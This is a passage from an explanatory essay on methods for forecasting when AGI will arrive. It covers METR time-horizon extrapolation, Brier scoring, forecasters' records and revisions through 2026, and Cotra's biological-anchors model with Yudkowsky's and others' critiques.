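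But a year of research in 1960 was a much smaller attempt than a year today, so a forecaster might count computing power instead of years. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. If it quadruples every year, next year's use will be three times everything used before, and Laplace's rule gives about a 75 percent chance of AGI next year. The rule would have given about the same chance in every earlier year of such growth, and AGI didn't arrive in any of them. Neither way of counting is satisfactory, and the historical record doesn't show which is better.

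Comparisons are more informative about what happens after an AI exists. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across manufacturing, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Forecasting when AI will change the economy requires deciding which of these is the better guide, and the answer may be different for writing emails than for rebuilding a factory.

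### Extending a trend

The most widely used trend comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks and then give the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target / present horizon)

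Suppose, for illustration, that the present horizon is 8 hours and the target is 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The target is 250 times the present horizon, or about eight doublings. The trend would reach it in 32 months at 4 months per doubling, or in 56 months at 7 months per doubling.

| Target | Doublings from 8 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | 2.3 | 9 months | 16 months |
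| A working month (167 hours) | 4.4 | 18 months | 31 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 8.0 | 32 months | 56 months |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 13.3 | 53 months | 93 months |

The table assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, the trend reaches 2,000 hours in 23 months instead of 32, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each doubling is instead 10% longer than the one before, reaching 2,000 hours takes 46 months. These curves are hard to distinguish with only a few years of noisy data.

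METR's measurements up to 2025 showed AI time horizons doubling about every seven months. In December 2025, METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, as the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #157*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put the recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

METR estimated a time horizon of 14.5 hours in February 2026. A horizon of a working year is about seven doublings longer, and would be reached in mid-2028 if the horizon doubles every 4 months, or in spring 2030 if it doubles every 7. But METR's uncertainty range for the estimate ran from about 6 to 98 hours, because few of its tasks were still hard enough to test the model. The ends of that range are four doublings apart, which is 16 months even at the faster rate.

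A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for most jobs. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which passed three hours in April 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Reaching 2,000 hours from there would take 9.4 doublings, so the same calculation gives mid-2029 or late 2031.

### What critics say about the horizon trend

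Some of the sharpest criticism of the method comes from people who have relied on it. The AI Futures Project used time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) said that this approach had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend upwards as companies put more computing power and better methods into training.

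The first weakness had already affected the group's forecast dates. In April, the group had cut the horizon it required from three years to one. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at the recent rate, without any improvement in AI systems.

A second criticism is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, because they come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the result is a poor guide to how AI affects programmers now. The trial is still good evidence that test scores can rise well ahead of usefulness, and that users can misjudge whether AI is speeding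 them up or slowing them down.

Sarma and colleagues add that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau, the two things that would matter most. Developers may also train for the tests people watch, so that scores improve faster than the ability the tests are meant to measure.

Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They subtract one before looking for a doubling time, since an uplift of one means no help. If engineers went from 1.5 times their normal speed to 3 times, the extra speed would have doubled twice, from 0.5 to 2. Uplift is closer to the target than a test score is. But measuring it depends on engineers' own reports, and the METR trial is a reason to be careful with those.

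### Judgement and other people

Extrapolating a trend gives a date, which the forecaster has to turn into a probability. One way is to estimate how likely the trend is to hold. Suppose a model based on the trend gives a 60 percent chance of some event by 2028. The forecaster thinks the model has a 70 percent chance of being roughly right, and would give the event a 10 percent chance if the model is wrong. The overall forecast is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45 percent. The 70 percent is a guess, but using the model's 60 percent unadjusted would assume that the model is certain to be roughly right.

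Combining forecasts tends to cancel individual forecasters' mistakes, but there is more than one way to combine them. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains how analysts do it for the large surveys of AI researchers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs and then merges the curves, and both steps require judgement.

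The same expert forecasts can produce different headline numbers, depending on how they are combined. If three experts give an event chances of 2, 10 and 90 percent, the median is 10 percent and the average is 34 percent. Averaging the logarithms of their odds, which many forecasting researchers favour, gives 21 percent.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus let thousands of people update their estimates at any time, so their forecasts react faster than a yearly survey. But a platform needs criteria that a moderator can apply. Sarma and colleagues think this makes its forecast dates earlier, because a target narrow enough to check is usually easier to reach than AGI as most people imagine it. If all the forecasters have read the same METR graph, adding more forecasters won't cancel out an error in the graph.

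### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time. The commonest way of scoring forecasts is the Brier score,

(1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything gets 0.25.

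Suppose three people forecast ten events. Four of the first five happen, and one of the last five.

| Forecaster | First five | Last five | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% each | 50% each | 0.25 |
| Informed | 80% each | 20% each | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 100% each | 0% each | 0.20 |

The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since half of the ten events happened, but the forecasts don't help anyone distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't. The informed forecaster is equally well calibrated and much more useful. The overconfident forecaster distinguishes the events just as well as the informed one but loses points for the two surprises.

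The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

### The forecasts of late 2026

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029.

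Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. That suggests either bad luck or a flawed model, and they were still looking for what had gone wrong when they published.

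The group tried several methods. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing research directions gave July or September 2027. Trends in how much of Anthropic's research AI had automated gave late 2027, and engineers' reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. The group also kept its old model but discarded every run that didn't match METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. These dates agree fairly well, but the agreement is less impressive than it seems because they rely heavily on evidence from a single company. Discarding runs also leaves the old model's structure unchanged, even though that model had predicted METR's estimate poorly.

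In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He complained that people were correcting for having failed to update months earlier, and warned that a small change in how fast AI accelerates changes the date dramatically.

Legg's forecast has been unusually steady. He had long given "minimal AGI" a 50 percent chance by 2028, and repeated this in September. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he defines it as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which could also do things such as develop new scientific theories, to follow three to six years later. In late November, Digg reported that he had provisionally raised minimal AGI to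 65 percent before 2028.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast much more. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and in October 2026 that it could be two or three. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026) reported this change, along with other experts' revisions, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

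| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI does the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
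| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the platform's own criteria | Median about 2033 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |

Legg's 65 percent is less bold than it looks in the table, because minimal AGI is far easier to achieve than an AI that beats top experts at everything. An AI that could do the latter would also count as minimal AGI, so anyone at the upper end of the AI Futures Project's range has to give minimal AGI at least 65 percent, and probably a good deal more.

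The survey's forecast of 2047 is the latest of these dates, but it is also the oldest forecast. Its respondents answered before AI agents were working alone for hours, and their median was already 13 years earlier than in the previous survey in 2022. The gap between 2027 and 2047 is therefore larger than the disagreement among well-informed people today, though some researchers still expect current methods to stall.

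### The record since 2020

None of those forecasts can be scored yet, but many smaller ones can. In October 2026 Todd, who writes about AI timelines, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Several of the questions came from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that Todd had joined. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting geopolitical questions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the numerical predictions in their own April 2025 scenario and also scored a survey of forecasts for 2025.

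| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (Todd, August 2025) | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming (Todd, August 2025) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
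| Share of work tasks done with AI help (most forecasters) | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | By October 2026 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs (AI 2027, April 2025) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
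| The same test (survey of forecasters) | 88% by end of 2025 | 81% |

Most of the forecasting errors were underestimates of how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it.

The largest miss was in mathematics. The researchers' median forecast was nearly 30 years away, but according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, less than two years later. In September OpenAI had also published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by December 2027. In the LEAP results of November 2025, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave no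 more than 30 percent. If the solution holds up, Todd's forecast would have a Brier score of 0.86, while the first group of experts would score 0.04 or better and the second 0.49 or worse.

Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often set his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the early part of the curve. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent takes as long as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, so a test on which scores seem stuck at a low level may be a year or two from being solved.

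The misses are correlated because FrontierMath scores, coding scores and company revenues all depend on the same underlying progress, so one mistake about its speed could produce most of the errors in the table. The record is good evidence that forecasters in 2025 missed an acceleration, but weaker evidence that forecasters generally underestimate the speed of progress. It is also a poor reason to take two years off every new forecast.

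Public figures have tended to err the other way. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists prominent predictions, and by September only one of the five it had settled had come true, which was an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is tiny, and the site deliberately picks the loudest claims. A tally of hits and misses also treats a prediction that comes true six months late like one that never does. Todd found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

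AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, was slightly too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on its measurable predictions in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace described, and later raised this to about 75 percent. The estimate depended partly on a curve they had published, which was drawn incorrectly. METR's 80 percent coding horizon had grown at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their model. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

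The group lengthened its timelines at the end of 2025, partly because measured progress that year had been slow. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that the group's model now forecast superintelligence in 2034. By April 2026 Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder in mid-2028, and by November he expected the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Forecasters should change their minds on new evidence, but swings of several years within eleven months suggest that each forecast deserved a wider range than its headline date implied.

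Longer-range forecasts have also moved earlier. On Metaculus, the median date for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the forecast's premises held up well but its date was about twenty years too late.

Forecasters did well on the economy. Most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

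### Scores for an event without precedent

Design arguments give no dates or probabilities, so they can't produce a track record like this one, which forecasters can learn from. By the end of 2025, Todd could see which of his forecasts were failing and why, and he reports that his later ones were more accurate.

Scoring forecasts works best for questions that come up often, and AGI will arrive at most once. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 10 percent. If it arrives by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by six to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by 90 to 40, or a little over two to one. Someone who strongly preferred either forecaster beforehand could reasonably still prefer them afterwards.

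People judge AGI forecasters by how they do on smaller questions, but that skill may not carry over to AGI. Metaculus forecasts have been well calibrated on resolved questions, but most of those were short-term and clearly defined. In a tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and subject experts argued for months and still disagreed widely about AI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, in which the experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Many of those predictions put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. That pattern has weakened, since many forecasts made in 2026 put AGI only two or three years away, so they can soon be checked.

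Forecasts can also change what they describe. Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, and the semiconductor industry then planned its research around staying on that curve. A prediction of AGI in 2027 might attract investment that brings AGI sooner, or alarm governments into delaying it. Hassabis has acknowledged that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which makes it harder to treat his dates as plain estimates. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow down, but their forecast assumes that nobody does, so nobody could score it if governments and companies followed their advice.

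## Can an estimate of what would suffice to build AI be turned into a date?

A design argument contains no date, but it can come with a cost, and people can often extrapolate how costs and budgets will change. Suppose an analyst shows that a design d would work and would cost C(d). Whatever the cheapest workable design turns out to be, it can't cost more than that:

cost of the cheapest workable design ≤ C(d)

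So once somebody can afford C(d), they can afford a machine that works. An analyst who also estimates how long development would take and whether anybody would try can then give a date by which the machine should exist.

In an invented case, a machine would cost $10 billion today, nobody will spend more than $1 billion on it, and its cost halves every two years. The cost has to fall tenfold, which takes 3.3 halvings, or 6.6 years. With three years for development, the machine should exist in a little under ten years. But a different design, unknown to the analyst, would cost only $2 billion today. It becomes affordable in two years and could be running in five, so ten years is correct as a latest plausible date but a poor guess at the most likely one.

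### Three probabilities

A forecast for one route to a machine multiplies three probabilities:

P(by t) = P(feasible) × P(pursued in time, given feasible) × P(finished by t, given both)

Suppose a forecaster gives a design a 90 percent chance of being workable. If it is workable, the forecaster sees a 70 percent chance that somebody with enough money starts early enough, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that they finish by 2040. The forecast is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 38 percent. Proof that the design is workable would raise the forecast to 42 percent. If a government committed the money tomorrow, making an early enough start certain, the forecast would rise to 54 percent without anyone learning anything new about the design.

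This product, 0.38, covers only one route. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that some other route produces the machine by 2040 if this one doesn't. The chance that the machine exists by 2040 is then 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50 percent. The probability for a single route is therefore a minimum for the probability that the machine exists by a given date, and the route's median date can't be earlier than the machine's.

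### Moravec's supercomputer

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of human-level AI based on the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky (2021) recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that Moravec used the retina, the part of the nervous system whose computations researchers understood best, to estimate that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He then extended the trend in supercomputer speeds to project a machine that fast by about 2010, and he expected human-level AI at around the same time.

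The hardware Moravec had forecast for 2010 was available in 2008, but human-level AI was not. His date had seemed safe because computers were getting faster so quickly that even if he had underestimated the brain's computing power by a factor of 100, the date would have moved by only about seven years.

Moravec's estimate covered the computation needed to run a mind but left out the computation needed to produce one. OpenAI used about 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. A computer of the speed Moravec projected would have taken more than 300 years to perform that many, and GPT-3 was well short of human-level. Yudkowsky, who helped to found the field of AI safety, points out that few people in 1988 would have thought to include training. Programmers at the time wrote a chess program and ran it with little or no training.

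### Brains, lifetimes and evolution

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, repeated the exercise with training included. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she asked how many operations (single additions or multiplications) it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Since no theory gives the number, she estimated the computation used by the natural processes that produced human intelligence.

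She put the most weight on a neural network as powerful as the brain. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated the brain at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. A figure near the middle comes from about 10¹⁵ synapses that each pass on a signal roughly once a second, if each signal does the work of one operation. Cotra assumed that AI would be ten times less efficient than nature, which gives 10¹⁶. A network of the 2020 type running at that speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. To train it would take

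training operations = F × H × N

where F is the number of operations for each second of experience, H is the "effective horizon" in seconds, and N is the number of training examples. N grows with the number of parameters, at a rate she took from theory and from experiments on existing networks.

The effective horizon is how much experience is needed during training to determine whether a change to the network has helped. It may be about a second for predicting the next word of a text, and years for learning to run a company. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and she considered everything from one second to several years plausible. With roughly 10¹⁴ examples, training would take 3 × 10³¹ operations if the horizon is 30 seconds, 3 × 10³⁴ if it is about eight hours, and 3 × 10³⁷ if it is about a year.

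Her other three anchors start elsewhere:

- **Lifetime.** A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations per second for the billion seconds from birth to age 32 performs 10²⁴ operations. Cotra raised this to a median of 10²⁸, because engineers' first products are usually less efficient than nature's, and because training runs close to the lower figure had already taken place without producing anything transformative.
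- **Genome.** The human genome holds about 750 million bytes. This anchor gives the network that many parameters and a horizon of years, since natural selection had to wait for a brain to grow and be used before it could test a change in the genes.
- **Evolution.** About 10²⁰ animals with neurons, each computing about as much as a nematode worm (10⁵ operations per second), over 10¹⁶ seconds, come to 10⁴¹ operations.

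Epoch AI lists the medians and the weight that Cotra gave each anchor:

| Anchor | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Network, short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Network, medium horizon (up to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Network, long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all the anchors are much too low. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) gives the weights for the short and long horizons the other way round, which makes little difference to the result.

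The weights treat the anchors as competing guesses at one unknown number. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, his main criticism was of this "ecumenical" approach. The largest guess is ten trillion times the smallest, and no experiment can show how much weight each deserves. Even the largest might be too small, because it counts the computation in animals' brains but leaves out their surroundings. Anyone who re-ran evolution on a computer would also have to simulate food, predators and weather.

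### From operations to years

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so a training run of 10³³ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to make such a run affordable. Better algorithms would halve the operations required every two to three years, up to a limit. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy.

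The time left follows from

years = log(operations required / operations affordable) / log(yearly growth)

The medium-horizon estimate is 3 × 10³⁴ operations. On these trends, $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, and better algorithms would make them worth about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations run with 2020 algorithms. The estimate is nearly 20 million times larger than that. The affordable amount would grow about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, so it would reach the estimate in about 19 years, in 2044. The same arithmetic gives 2027 for the lifetime anchor and 2037 for the short horizon. The dates for the long horizon and evolution fall in the 2050s or later, because spending reaches its ceiling first.

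Cotra did this with a spread of values for each anchor. For every year, she multiplied the chance that the training run would be affordable under each anchor by that anchor's weight, then added up the results. As a made-up example, suppose the chances in 2045 were 95 percent for the lifetime anchor, 80 for the short horizon, 60 for the genome, 50 for the medium horizon, 15 for the long horizon and 5 for evolution. The weighted total would be 41 percent.

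Cotra's actual totals were 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. When she released the report, she wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her estimates were "very much in flux", but they were close to her own opinion. Cotra (2022) recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that she had put the chance at roughly 15 percent by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

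In terms of the three probabilities, most of this work went into estimating when somebody could afford a big enough training run. Cotra largely assumed that it would succeed. She also assumed that somebody would start one as soon as it was affordable, which was reasonable given how much money the resulting AI could make.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks the method is unsound whichever biological quantity it uses. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers obviously use energy in very different ways. He argues that they also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how they use it.

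On his account, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Available power rises, required power falls as knowledge grows, and AGI becomes possible when available power reaches the required level. Forecasters have a good graph only for available power. For required power, biology supplies one data point, from a process that worked with no knowledge at all.

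Cotra's model does include a term for better algorithms, which lowers the computing power required over time. Yudkowsky answers that AI hasn't progressed through steady halvings of that requirement. If algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years, then 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power should have been enough to match it using only the techniques of 2006, a decade before it beat the world's best Go players. He doubts that any amount of computing power would have been enough.

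A comparison of chess programs that Alexander reports partly supports each side. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had advised Cotra, found that modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. Hardware therefore mattered more for winning that championship. But the old algorithms could not be scaled up to play at the level of 2015, so better algorithms were essential to reaching it. Carl Shulman, another researcher, suggested that both could be true because new methods tend to appear once researchers have enough computing power to experiment with them. A forecaster who tracks computing power is then indirectly tracking algorithms as well.

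Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, responded to the comparison with watts. In the reply, which Alexander quotes, he says he would be interested in a forecast based on power use if AI had been improving steadily with power, and if machines had begun to see and to recognise speech just as their power use neared the brain's. Computation, unlike wattage, had that kind of record by 2021. This is a good answer, though it relies more on the recent history of AI than on biology.

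Alexander gives an example of an anchor with no such record to support it. In 1858 the longest ship was about 200 metres long, and ships were doubling in length roughly every 18 years. A Victorian looking for something that already travelled through space might have picked the Moon, guessed that it was 350 kilometres across (a tenth of its real width), and calculated that ships would reach that size in 2052. A ship as big as the Moon still could not leave the Earth, because size was not what kept ships from travelling through space. An estimate of the resources needed can be turned into a date only if there is a design that would work with those resources.

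Yudkowsky has the same doubt about a brain-sized neural network. He suspected that if developers enlarged GPT-3 and trained it in the same way, its performance would level off at about what he imagined GPT-4 would achieve. AI systems have since far surpassed GPT-4, partly because developers added new methods, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers, so nobody has tested his prediction about enlargement alone. But the broader worry, that neural networks would stop improving with extra computing power soon after 2021, has turned out to be wrong.

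### A latest date or a median?

Cotra's method looks like the inference from a sufficient cost. By the time a developer can afford to train one enormous model by brute force, someone will have built AI that way or found a cheaper way. Her dates would then be what she and her readers call a "soft upper bound", soft because they rest on probabilities and on trends that might break. In terms of the three probabilities, she forecast a single route, whose median should be later than the true median.

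Yet she presented 2052 as a central estimate, though she preferred to say 2050 because it sounded less precise. She had reasons to expect errors in the other direction as well. Developers might be able to afford the computing power but still lack suitable data, enough testing or permission from regulators. According to Epoch AI's summary, she expected the model to overstate the chances in the near term, when such obstacles matter most, and to understate them in the long term, when people would have had time to find other routes. The two errors might cancel out in the middle of the century, but the calculation of training costs doesn't show that they do, so anyone who uses 2052 as a median is relying on Cotra's judgement that they do.

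Yudkowsky's essay is a dialogue in which he questions the consistency of his own position. An imaginary Open Philanthropy asks how he can deny that the estimated date is an upper bound while insisting that it is too late. The date is an upper bound if the brute-force route would work, and if it might not, AI could arrive later than the estimate as easily as earlier. Yudkowsky grants that there is "some justice" in this and changes his position. He concludes that the biological estimate provides very little information about the date and, for separate reasons, that AI will come sooner than 2050.

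Karnofsky made the case for reading the report as a bound. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms. He thinks developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by blind trial and error on tasks that take years, and he says the report leaves out factors that are bound to matter. A climate model, by contrast, includes every major influence on temperature that its makers know about, so its central figure is a best guess. He uses Cotra's report to work out which probabilities a reasonable person could defend:

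| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's own estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

He reasons that by 2060 developers could afford almost any training run the report describes and would have had 40 years to deal with everything else. He would be "mildly surprised" if they had not succeeded. On most subjects he would translate that into a probability of 60 or 65 percent, but he lowered it to 50 because he thinks claims this large carry a burden of proof.

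The argument about cost supports only the lower ends of Karnofsky's ranges. If there will probably be enough money by 2060, an estimate of just a 5 percent chance by then needs explaining. But a sufficient cost gives a latest date and no earliest date, so it can't show that more than 50 percent by 2036 is too high. Karnofsky needed other premises for that, such as that 15 years might be too short to assemble the right training data, and that he saw no particular reason to expect a new approach to AI in that time. The 2036 ceiling now looks weakest, since many of the forecasts made in late 2026 give very advanced AI a better than even chance of arriving well before that year.

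### What the forecast got wrong

In February 2026 Alexander revisited the report on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, using John Crox's comparison of forecasts with data. The comparison also covered Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research and moved Cotra's median from 2053 to 2043.

The date depends on how fast effective compute grows, which is the number of operations available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use them. Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year. (Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply slower growth, about 2.5-fold.) Effective compute actually grew 10.7-fold a year. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes almost 22 years at the expected 3.6-fold rate and less than 12 at the actual rate.

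Cotra's forecasts of spending and of the price of computing were close, even though she wrote before companies began to build giant data centres for AI. She made a small error by leaving out the growing length of training runs, and a large one by underestimating progress in algorithms. She assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, but they improved by about 200 percent. In the simplified calculation for the medium horizon, correcting that number alone moves the date from 2044 to about 2032.

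Her figure came mainly from a single paper on image recognition, in which the operations needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought progress on a narrow, well-defined task would overstate progress towards transformative AI. But later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is still a lot to discover, than on tasks that earlier systems could already do. Even the paper's unadjusted rate, about 70 percent a year, would have been far too low.

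Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this and complained that an elaborate forecast could depend on one or two rough guesses. He was mostly worried about Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, but that part of the forecast caused no trouble. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the research group Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates of progress instead of ranges.

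Most readers missed how much these rates mattered, and Alexander's 2022 check shows why. He changed the weights on the anchors, lowered the ceiling on spending, slowed economic growth and the fall in computing prices, and sped up algorithmic progress. Faster algorithmic progress brings the date forward and most of his other changes push it back, so they largely cancelled out, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He concluded that the changes didn't do much, but changing one input at a time would have shown how much each one mattered.

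Errors in the anchors affected the date less than the critics expected. At 3.6-fold growth a year, a tenfold error in the operations required shifts the date by less than two years. The very high and very low anchors also offset each other, so a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same median as the full mixture. Alexander can't tell whether this was due to sound method or luck.

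He has a stronger case when he says that progress has come largely from more computing power and has been smooth enough to measure, as Cotra assumed. No new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected had replaced deep learning. But Yudkowsky had argued that AI would arrive before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded early or because researchers found something better, and the first of these possibilities looks correct.

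Alexander is less convincing when he treats the anchors as confirmed. He says they match AI's progress so far and the distance it still seems to have to go, but nobody can check the number of operations required until someone trains a transformative AI. He also uses METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a system can manage, as evidence about Cotra's effective horizons, which concern how long a system must wait for feedback during training. A system might learn to do a day's work from feedback that arrives every few seconds, so METR's results don't settle which effective horizon was right.

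When Crox put the observed growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave AGI in 2030. Alexander correctly observes that this fits the current mood, but that agreement doesn't test the forecast. Still, a method that would have given about 2030 with the right rate of algorithmic progress is considerably better than the critics' comparison with watts suggests. The 2052 estimate has not failed as a latest date, though it now looks late as a median.

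### Drexler's petaflop machine

In a chapter of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler also compares computers with brains, but he doesn't try to derive a date. He asks whether a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second (one petaflop per second) would match the basic capacity of the human brain. In 2017 such a machine cost about $150,000.

He avoids counting synapses. Instead, he picks a narrow task that both brains and machines can do and compares two fractions, the share of the brain's activity that the task would take up and the share of the petaflop machine that it does take up:

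R = share of brain / share of machine

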